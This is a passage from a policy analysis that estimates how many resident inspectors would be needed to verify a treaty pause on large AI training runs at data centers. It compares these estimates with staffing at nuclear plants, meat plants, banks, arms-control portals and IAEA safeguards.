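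At a site that did a lot of small-scale training, approving the runs could take inspectors more time than all their other work, including guarding the site. Under the draft treaty, anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must first report all the training code and data and estimate the size of the run. An American and a Chinese inspector must then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Suppose that 1% of the chips at a 100 MW site were used only for runs of 10^22 operations, the smallest that need approval. Each run would take nearly eight hours, so there would be about 1,150 a year. If both inspectors spent a working day on each, the reviews would take about 18,000 hours a year, the work of 12 people. Runs ten times as large would need a tenth as many reviewers, and the draft allows a presumption of approval for categories such as medical technology.

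Baker and colleagues would also have someone interview staff, and they favour whistleblower programmes, which take much less preparation than new monitoring hardware. Resident inspectors would get to know the technicians better than visiting inspectors would, so a technician with a worry would know whom to approach. Colleagues might notice the conversation, however, so staff would still need a confidential channel elsewhere.

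### Switched-off sites and working sites

The inspectors' work is much easier at a site where the AI chips are off. A 10^26 run that takes 90 days draws 30 to 47 MW, which would be obvious on the site's power meter. A 10^24 run over the same period draws only 0.3 to 0.5 MW, which might pass for lighting, ventilation and offices. If electricians disconnected the racks and inspectors sealed the breakers, one person with a set of cameras could probably keep watch.

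Scher and Thiergart see shutdown as a measure for emergencies and transitions, because AI systems may be doing valuable work or supporting critical services. The draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models (inference). At such a site the chips are busy day and night, and inspectors have to show that hardly any of the work is forbidden training.

The amount inspectors must check follows from compute accounting, in which they verify how the operator used some share of the chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), then try to show that the rest is too small for a forbidden run. The next table gives the share they would have to verify over 90 days, under the same assumptions as before: 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt, working at 35% of peak speed in the 16-bit format.

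| Size of the forbidden run | 100 MW site | 1 GW campus |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 65% | 96.5% |
| 10^25 operations | 96.5% | 99.65% |
| 10^24 operations | 99.65% | 99.965% |

Inspectors at a 100 MW site could perhaps account for 65% of the chip-hours by examining the largest jobs, but no realistic number of inspectors could verify 99.65% that way. At limits low enough to require that, they would need some physical restriction on what the chips can do.

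Scher and Thiergart think the most promising restriction is on the network. Groups of, for example, 128 chips would exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the site. The slow connection would be enough to answer users' questions in text but not to train efficiently across many groups. Inspectors could check the restriction by examining the network equipment, without seeing any code. A 100 MW site would have about 820 groups, so a network engineer inspecting eight a day would need about 100 working days to inspect them all.

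The restriction might block inference with images or video, and training methods may change in ways that get around it. It would also not fully enforce the treaty's limit, because 128 H100s working alone could finish a 10^24 run in about 260 days.

### The skills each shift needs

Most of the skilled work can wait until morning. At night an inspector mainly has to notice that something has changed, preserve the evidence and call someone.

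Scher and Thiergart describe a technique that would let inspectors do more of the difficult work during the day. An inspector reviews the code of an approved job and records the power the chips draw while running it. After that, anyone can compare new power readings with that baseline. Scher and Thiergart warn that without the code review, an operator could disguise training as inference, for example by running it 20% slower. A new model or major software update would probably need a new baseline, so a specialist who covered several sites would have plenty of work.

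The table sorts the skills by when and where inspectors would use them.

| Skill | On every shift | On weekdays | Shared by a regional team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper detection | Check seals, cameras and gates | Investigate broken seals | Examine suspect seals and devices in a laboratory |
| Electrical and cooling engineering | Read meters and compare them with the baseline | | Survey cables, cooling and building plans; calibrate meters |
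| Cluster operation | Read the register of jobs; spot work that nobody scheduled | Compare the register with chip counts and repairs | |
| Networking | Notice new cables or equipment | Inspect connections and bandwidth limits | Install and test monitoring devices |
| Machine-learning workload analysis | | Review code, if the site trains models | Choose samples for re-running; measure baselines |

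This division is a judgment, and its most debatable part is keeping machine-learning analysts off the night shift. That choice depends on how long a forbidden run takes. At 35% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 33 days for a run of 10^26 operations, so an analyst who works weekdays has time to catch it. The same chips would pass 10^24 operations in about eight hours, so a run of that size could finish overnight. An analyst on duty might not diagnose it in time either, and keeping the logs and recordings intact until morning matters more.

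The people on every shift would therefore be technicians rather than researchers. Someone who has run servers or maintained electrical equipment could learn to work with the seals and the register, and would be easier to hire than an analyst, because AI companies also want analysts.

### From one post to six people

A year has 8,760 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 52 weeks works 2,080 of them, so one post takes at least 4.2 people. Nobody works every week of the year, of course. A more realistic figure comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). To set its hourly rates, the agency estimates how many hours a year an employee in its licensing and inspection programmes spends directly on that work, leaving out annual leave, sick leave, holidays, training and general administration. For 2026 the answer is 1,481 hours.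 The relief factor is then

8,760 ÷ 1,481 = 5.9.

The estimate is a rolling average of the hours that staff recorded. The previous year's estimate was 1,507 hours, which would give a relief factor of 5.8. The agency attributes the fall mainly to more leave and training, and partly to the unusually productive pandemic years dropping out of the average.

The relief factor of 5.9 could be too high for data centers. The gap between 2,080 and 1,481 hours is 599 hours, and an inspector could do some of the training and paperwork at the post on a quiet night. If half of the 599 hours overlapped with the watch, the relief factor would fall to 4.9. It could also be too low, because it doesn't allow for vacancies. If one job in ten were vacant, the agency would need 6.6 positions to keep a post filled.

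Shift length hardly changes the number of people a post takes, since the hours to cover are the same, but shorter shifts mean more handovers. At each handover, the outgoing inspector has to explain which seals are broken, which alarms nobody has traced and what equipment is waiting at the gate. The table assumes this takes half an hour, during which the agency pays two people for one post.

| | 8-hour shifts | 12-hour shifts |
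|---|---|---|
| Shifts a year at one post | 1,095 | 730 |
| Shifts a year for each inspector | 185 | 123 |
| Handovers a day | 3 | 2 |
| Extra paid hours a year for handovers | 548 | 365 |
| Inspectors per post, without handovers | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Inspectors per post, with handovers | 6.3 | 6.2 |

Twelve-hour shifts save about a tenth of a person per post and a third of the commuting, which could matter at a remote site. But the job is largely noticing small changes, and people get worse at that as they tire towards the end of a long night. Because the difference in cost is so small, the agency should choose whichever roster keeps inspectors alert.

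Six people per post is a convenient number for a roster. Each would average 28 hours a week on watch, leaving 12 hours of a 40-hour week for everything else. Those 12 hours add up to 624 a year, slightly more than the 599 that the NRC's figure implies. Over six weeks, each person would work seven day shifts and seven night shifts if shifts lasted 12 hours, or seven morning, seven evening and seven night shifts if they lasted 8 hours.

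Five people per post would each have only 333 hours a year, a little over eight weeks, for leave, holidays, sickness and training. That might work for a few months, but a bad flu season would leave gaps in coverage. Once handovers are included, even six people would fall short by 40 hours each per year with 12-hour shifts, or 70 with 8-hour shifts. Some overtime would cover the difference.

### Whether one inspector should ever be alone

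One post satisfies the definition of continuous coverage, but there are good reasons to fill two. An inspector who is walking round the halls can't also watch the gate. Meals and toilet breaks leave a single post empty several times a shift, and an operator who wanted to move equipment would soon learn the times. A lone inspector is also easier to bribe or threaten, and any dispute about what happened at 3 a.m. comes down to one person's word against the operator's. A second inspector also makes the rounds safer, since they include rooms full of high-voltage equipment.

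However, a second post doubles the cost of coverage. The operator's own staff could deal with an accident, and recordings could settle many disputes. A cheaper arrangement would pair the lone inspector with a colleague in a regional control room who watches the same cameras. If one control-room post served five sites, they would need six posts in total, or about 35 people, compared with 59 for two inspectors on duty at every site. The remote colleague would depend on cameras and a data link that the operator might be able to interrupt, so the arrangement seems better suited to switched-off sites and cooperative companies than to a treaty between rivals.

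A treaty might require at least two posts at every site, because the United States and China might each insist on having their own inspector present at all hours. The two inspectors on duty would also have reason to watch each other.

### Model rosters

The table below gives rosters with one, two and three posts for a single 100 MW building and for a 1 GW campus with five buildings inside one fence. Both sites run finished models.

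| Posts | People to fill them | 100 MW building | 1 GW campus | Total staff, 100 MW | Total staff, 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Gate and cameras; rounds only when the gate is shut | Gate and cameras only | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | One at the gate and cameras, one on rounds | One at the gate and cameras, one visiting each building about once a shift | 14 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | As above, plus one reading job and power records | One at the gate and cameras, two on rounds | 20 | 24 |

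The totals also include specialists. Staffing a weekday desk for 40 hours a week, all year, takes 1.4 people, calculated the same way as for the posts. The 100 MW building gets one such desk, for chip counts and network checks, plus the equivalent of one full-time person from the regional team. The campus gets three desks and two people from the team. In the cost equation, a desk counts as 0.24 of a post.

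Two posts, or about 12 people, seem the sensible minimum for a 100 MW site. An inspector at a third post would mostly read records that somebody could read the next day. A 1 GW campus needs three posts, because one inspector visiting five buildings would spend about an hour in each and have little time left for anything unexpected. One post and a remote colleague could be enough for a switched-off site of either size.

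The relief factor is the only input here based on measured data. The numbers of posts and desks, the regional share and the length of a round are judgments, and none of the verification papers cited here tests them. A reader who disagrees can add or subtract six people for each post.

The layout of a campus could matter more than its power. If each of the five buildings had its own gate and each gate needed an inspector, the gates and a control room would take six posts, or about 35 people. An operator could avoid most of these posts by sending all deliveries through one entrance, so a regulator might reasonably make that a condition of running a large campus. Code reviewers could also change the totals, as in the earlier example, where they added 12 people. The rosters assume the site trains no models that need approval.

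### Comparison with the operators' own staff

Data centers employ few people for their size, so a dozen inspectors would be a noticeable addition. Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers* reports that a few companies told Senate investigators to expect about one permanent job per megawatt, or about 100 jobs at a 100 MW site. Many others refused to share numbers. UA.News' *US Senate questions benefits of AI data centers* reports that the offices of Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal ran the inquiry and asked seven companies for information. Both articles rely on a report in TIME.

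The companies' ratio is for electricity demand, which includes cooling and other overhead. A site with 100 MW of IT power would draw about 120 to 140 MW and so employ perhaps 120 to 140 people, or about ten to twelve for each of the 12 inspectors. At a 1 GW campus, the same ratio gives 1,200 to 1,400 employees, or 50 or more for each of 24 inspectors.

Other evidence roughly agrees with the companies' figures. *Artificial Jobs*, by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, counts about 5,400 permanent jobs in Virginia from state data on announced projects. With a state estimate of 5,050 MW of capacity in 2024, that is 1.07 jobs per megawatt if every announced job exists. The group's estimate of at least 23,000 permanent jobs nationwide implies about 1.5 per megawatt. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* finds roughly 100 to 200 additional jobs in a typical county after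 its first large data center, though these are jobs across the whole county.

Some sites have far fewer. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* notes that a facility can operate with only a few dozen employees, including technicians, guards, landscapers and cleaners. The ratio may also fall as sites grow, since a building with ten times the power doesn't need ten times as many guards. At a site with 40 employees, 12 inspectors would be a large presence.

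Comparing the number of inspectors with the number of staff is more useful for the night shift. If a 100 MW site had 120 employees and half of them worked only on weekdays, the other 60 would be enough to keep about ten people in the building at any hour. Two inspectors could plausibly know all ten by name and follow any unusual repair. A 1 GW campus would have about 100 people in five buildings at night, too many for three inspectors to follow, so the inspectors would have to rely much more on seals and recordings.

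Inspectors would also create work for the operator. The draft treaty requires supervised access to training data, and most companies would presumably want an employee to accompany any inspector through the server halls. If each inspector on rounds needed an escort at every hour, the operator would need about six more people for each of those posts.

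## Resident inspectors in American nuclear plants, meat plants and banks

The two-post roster puts 12 inspectors on watch duty at a 100 MW data center, and 14 people in all, including specialists. American regulators already keep staff inside nuclear plants, slaughterhouses and the largest banks, which gives some idea of whether a team that size is unusual. A nuclear plant normally has two resident inspectors, a large slaughterhouse can need about 20, and the biggest American bank has had around a hundred examiners.

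### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expected to oversee 95 operating power reactors in 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026*. These are on about 55 sites, many of which have two or three reactors. At the end of 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, including some at nuclear fuel factories and reactor construction sites. Each power plant has at least two, and dividing all 150 among the 55 sites would give about 2.7 each, so the average power plant has between 2 and 2.7.

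The minimum of two residents is older than the present inspection system. The NRC adopted it partly because inspectors in constant contact with plant staff might lose their objectivity (NRC 1999). In 1988 it adopted a policy called N+1, which gave a site with several reactors one more resident than it had reactors. For today's reactors, that would mean about 150 residents at power plants alone. The commissioners voted on loosening N+1 in 1999, and the voting record includes a condition that every site keep at least two residents (NRC 1999).

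The latest cuts left that minimum in place. The NRC staff paper that proposed them, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), assumes that every operating power reactor site keeps at least two residents. The assumption covers only the current large reactors, and the agency has not yet decided whether new, smaller designs need residents. In June the NRC (2026) also rewrote its manual's description of the resident programme to reflect changes in site staffing.

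Residents are generalists. On an ordinary day they read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, walk through parts of the plant and ask employees about safety concerns. Most have an engineering or science degree, and all must pass an examination by a qualification board. They usually live nearby, but the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. As of 2022, they could stay at one plant for at most seven years. Data center inspectors would probably need similar rules, especially if they sometimes worked alone.

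Nobody from the NRC is at the plant for most of the night, although the resident inspectors sometimes inspect at night and on weekends. A second resident adds little coverage if both work the same weekday hours. When no inspector is on site, the agency relies on the operator to call if something goes wrong.

The NRC expects little night work from resident inspectors at fuel factories that handle highly enriched uranium. Under its *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), residents should spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on weekends, holidays or weeknights between about 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., or about 1% of the roughly 4,500 hours in those periods. They should also avoid a predictable pattern. A factory with a single resident may go up to 10 working days in a row without cover, a limit that was six until 2025.

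Unpredictable visits would catch some kinds of forbidden training much more often than others. Suppose that an inspector made 25 night or weekend visits a year, each lasting two hours, at random times. A 100,000-chip cluster could finish a run of 10^24 operations in about eight hours. If it started one night at random, the chance that any visit would overlap with it is

1 − e^(−25 × (8 + 2) ÷ 4,500) ≈ 5%.

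A run of 10^26 operations would take the same cluster about 33 days, during which an inspector would make two or three such visits on average, in addition to weekday visits. The NRC's approach to covering nights could therefore work for a pause that forbids only very large runs. It would be nearly useless against short runs unless the logs and recordings were trustworthy.

### Inspection hours and the cuts of 2026

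Every plant gets a minimum set of inspections, which the NRC calls the baseline programme, however well it performs. Resident inspectors do part of this work and visiting specialists from regional offices do the rest. The table gives the yearly hours for a site with two reactors, before the cuts and under the staff's proposal.

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
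| Finding and fixing problems, events, performance data | 327 | 165 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** |

The table counts only hours of direct inspection. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2024) excludes preparation and report writing from these hours, so inspectors spend more time on each plant than the table suggests. The program began in 2000 with about 2,165 hours per site.

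The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March 2026 with two changes, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). A 175-hour engineering inspection will happen every three years instead of every year, which saves about 117 hours a year. The commissioners also kept a team visit on how plants find and fix their own problems, which the staff wanted to hold only when there was cause for concern. That visit averages 35 hours a year, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. If nothing else changed, the approved total is about 1,160 hours. The plan took effect on 1 July, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

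Most of the NRC's cut falls on the visiting specialists, while the resident inspectors stay on site. The residents lose a net 232 hours of baseline work per site, but the staff plan moves 40 to 80 of those hours to engineering inspections and about 60 to other work that regional inspectors used to do. The remaining 90 to 130 hours are a reserve for unexpected problems. Economising this way would be difficult for a data center programme, because its generalists would need the specialists for nearly everything involving code.

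The NRC is also handing plant operators the job of running the mock attacks that test their guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that operators will take over by 2028, with the NRC observing.

Current and former NRC officials disagree about whether the cuts are safe. The acting head of the agency's reactor office said that the inspections "don't yield a lot of safety benefit" in areas where the companies already perform well (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, where the operator's self-inspections had overlooked safety problems. In support of the cuts, the NRC cites a fall of about 60% in potentially serious events since 2000 and a rate of emergency shutdowns about half that of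 the programme's first five years.

The NRC's findings offer some evidence that daily presence is worth paying for. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure for checking how plants find and fix problems. Twelve ranked above the lowest grade of seriousness, and all of them came from residents and regional inspectors doing routine work or following up on particular problems, rather than from the team that visited every two years. Residents and regional inspectors had more opportunities to find problems than the team did, but providing those opportunities is the reason for having them there. Findings across the whole programme also hit a low in 2020, which the NRC attributes to the pandemic's effect on inspections.

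### Meat plants

Of the sites regulated in the United States, slaughterhouses come closest to being unable to operate without a government employee in the room. The Federal Meat Inspection Act of 1906 requires inspectors to examine livestock before slaughter and every carcass afterwards. A 1957 law requires them to examine the carcass of every bird in a poultry plant. A company cannot legally sell the meat across state lines without the federal mark of inspection. If inspectors from the Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) don't turn up, the line has to stop.

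Slaughter inspection is called continuous in meat law, but the inspector has to be there only while animals are moving down the line. Large plants commonly slaughter for one or two shifts and clean overnight. Plants that only cut, grind or cook meat get a visit during each shift, and one inspector may cover several of them in a day.

FSIS assigns its line inspectors by shift and line speed. Under the traditional system, a pig plant running at the top speed of 1,106 animals an hour needs seven inspectors on the line. The system FSIS introduced in 2019 needs at most three, because company employees first sort out the animals and carcasses that look unfit. The newer poultry system puts one inspector on a line of up to 140 birds a minute, or less than half a second per bird.

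The traditional pig plant runs two eight-hour shifts five days a week, or 4,160 hours a year for each inspection position. At the NRC's 1,481 working hours per employee, filling one position takes 2.8 people, so seven positions take about 20. That is more than the two-post roster for a 100 MW data center, even though the plant closes on weekends. FSIS employees may work more or fewer hours than the NRC's, but sites with a dozen inspectors clearly already exist.

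The national average is much lower. In the early 2020s FSIS had roughly 7,500 front-line inspectors and veterinarians for about 6,700 plants, or 1.1 per plant. Staffing varies widely between plants, since most don't slaughter anything.

An NRC inspection can wait a few weeks if a post is vacant, but a slaughter line cannot run with an empty inspector position. When FSIS is short of inspectors, it has to pay overtime, borrow inspectors from other plants or accept a slower line, and checks away from the line tend to suffer first. In 2013, automatic budget cuts threatened to furlough every inspector for up to about two weeks. That would have shut plants across the country, so Congress moved $55 million to FSIS to prevent it.

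A similar rule for data centers would require operators to switch off their AI chips whenever an inspector's post was empty. This would give the government a strong reason to keep the posts filled and operators a reason to help. But a data center that serves users all night cannot pause for a sick inspector as easily as a meat plant can delay a shift, so companies would presumably lobby for exceptions, and the agency would be under pressure to grant them.

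### Banks

The largest bank teams are far bigger than any team in the data center rosters. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners working inside JPMorgan Chase, and the Federal Reserve had roughly 40 more. The numbers have probably changed since. Such teams work under an examiner-in-charge and include specialists in lending, trading risk, capital, information technology and money laundering. They keep office hours and spend much of their time on the bank's internal reports.

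This makes them a better model for the embedded evaluators that AI companies have promised to host than for guards in a server hall. Those evaluators could also learn from bank examiners' failures. In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan's London office were building a portfolio of credit derivatives that eventually lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation reported the following year that the bank had left the portfolio's figures out of routine reports to the OCC, and that the agency had not pressed for them. About a hundred examiners had access to the bank, but they relied on it to tell them where to look.

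Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The OCC's own review concluded in 2017 that its examiners had known about hundreds of whistleblower complaints as early as 2010 and had failed to follow up properly. It is not clear that more staff would have helped, but a rule requiring an investigation after a certain number of complaints might have.

Data center inspectors could search for undeclared chips by walking through the building, which bank examiners cannot do for hidden trading positions. The inspectors would depend on the operator's records to detect forbidden work on declared chips, much as the examiners depended on the bank's records in 2012.

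### Comparison with a two-post data center

| | Inspectors per site | When someone is there |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | 2 to 2.7 | Weekdays, plus occasional nights and weekends |
| Meat or poultry plant, average | about 1.1 | Whenever the line runs; one visit a shift at plants that don't slaughter |
| Fast pig plant, traditional system, two shifts | about 20 on the line | Whenever the line runs |
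| JPMorgan Chase, 2012 | about 105 | Office hours |
| 100 MW data center, two posts | 12, plus about 2 specialists | Every hour of the year |

The data center figure is about six times the number of residents at a typical nuclear plant. Nearly all of the difference comes from keeping two people there through nights and weekends. If the two posts were staffed only on weekdays, with one resident each, the number would match the NRC's.

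The whole programme would still be modest by the standards of American inspection. At 14 people each, the 44 American sites with at least 100 MW would need 616 people, before any extra staff for the largest campuses. The NRC's 2026 budget request includes 483 full-time posts for overseeing operating reactors, nearly nine per power plant site, although some of those posts cover research reactors. The data center programme would therefore be perhaps a quarter larger than the NRC's and less than a tenth the size of the FSIS front line.

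Hiring could be harder than it looks from the totals. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the NRC lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. At that rate, hiring 616 inspectors would take about 14 years. The agency was shrinking on purpose, so its hiring rate is weak evidence of how fast a determined government could recruit. But Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the most experienced people were the ones leaving, and a new inspectorate would need people like them to train the rest. The cuts may also have created a supply of candidates, since some former NRC inspectors already know how to work at a plant every day and stay independent of its staff.

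The NRC's success with two inspectors per site is weak evidence that two would be enough to monitor a pause. NRC inspectors check safety at companies that mostly want safety too, because an accident would destroy their own plant. A developer that secretly broke a pause would expect to gain from it, and would know the inspectors' working hours.

If a nuclear inspector misses a faulty pump, there is also a fair chance that the pump will later fail or the reactor will shut down, which nobody can hide. The NRC counts problems revealed this way separately from those its inspectors identify. Inspectors enforcing a pause would lack this safeguard, because a secret training run that goes well produces no such failure, and the first outside sign of it might be a new model. A regulator therefore could not safely copy the NRC's practice of cutting inspection hours when the number of recorded problems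 falls, since a year without findings at a data center could mean either that the operator was honest or that the inspectors were looking in the wrong place.

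## Round-the-clock inspection under arms-control treaties

Arms-control treaties offer the closest precedents for watching a site around the clock in case its owner cheats. The best documented is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each country kept inspectors at the gate of one missile plant on the other's territory. They began in July 1988 and, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*, stopped on 31 May 2001, almost 13 years later. Inspectors have also stayed at plants that destroy chemical weapons, and the IAEA may keep people at the largest plutonium plants for most of the year.

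### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Americans watched a missile assembly plant at Votkinsk, roughly 700 miles east of Moscow. The Soviets watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, allowed each side at most 30 inspectors at the plant it watched. They could split into groups of at least two. The host had 20 days to reject a proposed inspector, and its escorts could follow accepted inspectors everywhere. The host had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to contain a banned missile before sending it out through a single gate, and the plant could have no more than two other exits.

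The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, a chapter of the American government's official history, describes the first shifts at Votkinsk. Four posts were staffed at all hours, by a duty officer and three inspectors. They moved in pairs and had a 4.7 km fence to patrol as well as the gate.

The Soviet commander at Magna told a reporter that his inspectors worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* (2019 reprint). If that meant one day in three, about seven of the first 22 inspectors were on duty at a time, though some of them were presumably asleep. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week, or two to three an hour, and the inspectors looked at every one that left. They could wave most of them through. They used a tape measure and a measuring rod to check only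 the vehicles that could hold something 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, the size of the Pershing II's first stage.

Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, partly because the planners had orders to keep the new inspection agency small, according to another chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The contractor's staff included electronics technicians, civil engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs, while military officers and treaty specialists led the team. Only some of the 30 stood watch. Four posts take 672 hours a week, which 12 people could cover by working 56 hours each. The others ran the small American settlement in Votkinsk, which was a closed Soviet city.

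The equipment arrived much later than the inspectors. By June 1989 the team had traffic lights, vehicle gates, cameras and infrared devices that measured passing trucks and railcars. The most important instrument, an X-ray machine called CargoScan, was not in place until January 1990, 18 months after the first shift.

The Americans wanted CargoScan, an X-ray machine, because Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. An inspector outside the railcar could not be sure which missile was inside. CargoScan measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which was enough to tell the two apart. The Soviets worried that the X-rays would also reveal secrets of the SS-25, and the two governments argued over the machine for some time. Inspectors could look inside a canister, but only eight times a year.

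### What the gates cost

The best figures come from the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990). It put the American cost of monitoring Votkinsk at $10 million to $20 million a year, and the cost of hosting the Soviet team at Magna at $20 million to $30 million a year. Setup cost another $45 million to $50 million for Votkinsk and $105 million to $110 million for Magna.

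Being inspected cost the United States more than inspecting. Hosting a Soviet team of up to 30 at Magna took 50 to 60 Americans, because escorts had to accompany the inspectors whenever they left their quarters and translators had to be available at all times. The government also reportedly spent about $100 million to protect communications near Magna, so that the inspectors could not collect information unrelated to the treaty. A Chinese team living beside an American data center would raise the same worry. At the Magna ratio, 12 foreign inspectors would need 20 to 24 escorts.

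Each team at Votkinsk stayed for about three weeks, so there were roughly 15 rotations a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each rotation cost $600,000 to $700,000 for staff and $45,000 to $80,000 for flights. It assumed inspectors were paid for twice as long as the inspection lasted, to allow for preparation, debriefing and rest. On that assumption, 30 people on site would require about 60 on the payroll, or 15 for each of the four posts, compared with the relief factor of 5.9 calculated earlier for inspectors who go home at night. The first Soviet team planned to stay for two to three months, and many later teams flew on the Soviet airline Aeroflot instead of military aircraft. Longer stays would save money, if inspectors will accept them.

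Official budgets from the period are not a reliable guide to what the programme cost. *Arms Control* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that agencies did not always record treaty costs separately and that the totals left out the salaries of full-time military staff. Hughes's contract was worth $1.8 million, but at the Congressional Budget Office's rate of $500 per contractor per day, 23 people on site would cost $4.2 million a year before allowing for time off, so the contract presumably covered only the beginning of the work. The Congressional Budget Office instead tried to estimate what a private firm would charge to do everything, which is the right measure for a new inspectorate, though the ranges are wide.

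The Congressional Budget Office expected the next treaty, START, to put American teams at four or five Soviet plants for a total of $25 million to $75 million a year. That is $5 million to $19 million per plant, compared with $10 million to $20 million at Votkinsk. These estimates suggest that inspecting more plants would have lowered the cost of each one somewhat at the low end and hardly at all at the high end.

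### Plants that destroy chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives international inspectors access to each destruction plant whenever it is destroying weapons. They use observation and on-site instruments to check the type and quantity of weapons entering the plant and to confirm that the plant has destroyed them. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which rotates them through the plants. The destruction of declared stockpiles ended in July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last munitions.

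Around 2008, a busy period, the OPCW had roughly 175 inspectors and a budget of about €75 million, about half of it for verification. Most of the inspectors' time went to destruction plants, of which about ten were running. If three quarters of their time went to these plants and each inspector spent 150 days a year on mission, the plants would have received about 19,500 inspector-days a year. That is about 13 inspectors on the payroll per plant, with five on site at any time. Three quarters of the verification budget, split among the ten plants, would be about €2.8 million each, or roughly $6 million in today's money.

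The mission days and the three-quarters share are assumptions, and the result is accurate to within a factor of two at best. It leaves out what the host country spent. Still, 13 inspectors per plant is close to the 14 people in the two-post data center roster. If two inspectors were on duty at all times, the OPCW would have employed about 6.5 people per post.

The Congressional Budget Office forecast that a 1990 chemical weapons agreement with the Soviet Union would cost the United States $15 million to $70 million a year. That agreement was narrower than the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the forecast can't be compared directly with the OPCW's budget.

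### Nuclear safeguards and the limit on inspection days

The IAEA checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its inspectors visit most plants rather than staying on site. The agency spends about €150 million a year on safeguards at around 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of roughly €115,000 each, which is too little to staff one post around the clock.

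Governments negotiated a limit on how much inspection they would have to accept. It is in paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153, the model agreement that the IAEA published in 1972 for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, the most routine inspection allowed is

30 × √E person-days a year,

where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput of nuclear material, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. A person-day is up to eight hours of access for one inspector.

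Effective kilograms measure nuclear material by its usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight times the square of its enrichment, so 100 kg of uranium enriched to 90% is 100 × 0.9² = 81 effective kilograms. The formula would allow a plant with that much uranium 270 person-days of inspection, but the agreement sets a floor of one and a half person-years, which it defines as 450 person-days. This floor applies to plants with less than 225 effective kilograms.

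Now take a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The ceiling would be

30 × √8,000 ≈ 2,680 person-days.

One round-the-clock post takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, so the limit would allow about two and a half such posts. At a relief factor of 5.9, filling them would take 14 to 15 inspectors, about the same as the data center roster. The limit allows one continuous post at about 1,330 kg of plutonium and a second at about 5,330 kg. The agency normally uses less than the limit. It can keep inspectors at a reprocessing plant continuously while the plant runs, then send fewer when it is idle.

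Plants that enrich uranium to 5% or less come under a looser limit of 100 person-days a year plus 0.4 × E. A plant producing 1,000 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5% each year has an E of 2,025, so its limit is 910 person-days, not quite enough to staff one round-the-clock post. In 1983 the countries with centrifuge plants agreed to much lighter inspection of the centrifuge halls. Inspectors visit the halls at short notice, and the guideline for a plant of moderate size is four to 12 such visits a year. The owners wanted to protect the design of their centrifuges, and the IAEA accepted that these visits, together with measurements elsewhere in the plant, would be enough.

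The IAEA did more monitoring in Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal, which gave inspectors access to the enrichment buildings at Natanz as often as every day. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2017 that inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran, or about eight inspectors in the whole country on an average day. They had also put about 2,000 seals on material and equipment. The IAEA had estimated the additional cost of the deal at €9.2 million a year, about $14 million today. Iran stopped complying with the extra monitoring in February 2021.

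Daily presence was enough in Iran because producing enough material for a bomb would have taken much longer than a night. The IAEA bases its inspection frequency partly on how long it would take to convert nuclear material for use in a bomb, which is a matter of weeks for the most dangerous materials. Under a data center agreement with a low computing limit, inspectors would have to detect a violation within hours.

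### Staff and cost per site

The next table compares the programmes using exchange rates of the time and the assumption that American consumer prices have risen by a factor of 2.5 since 1990, 1.5 since 2008 and 1.4 since 2015.

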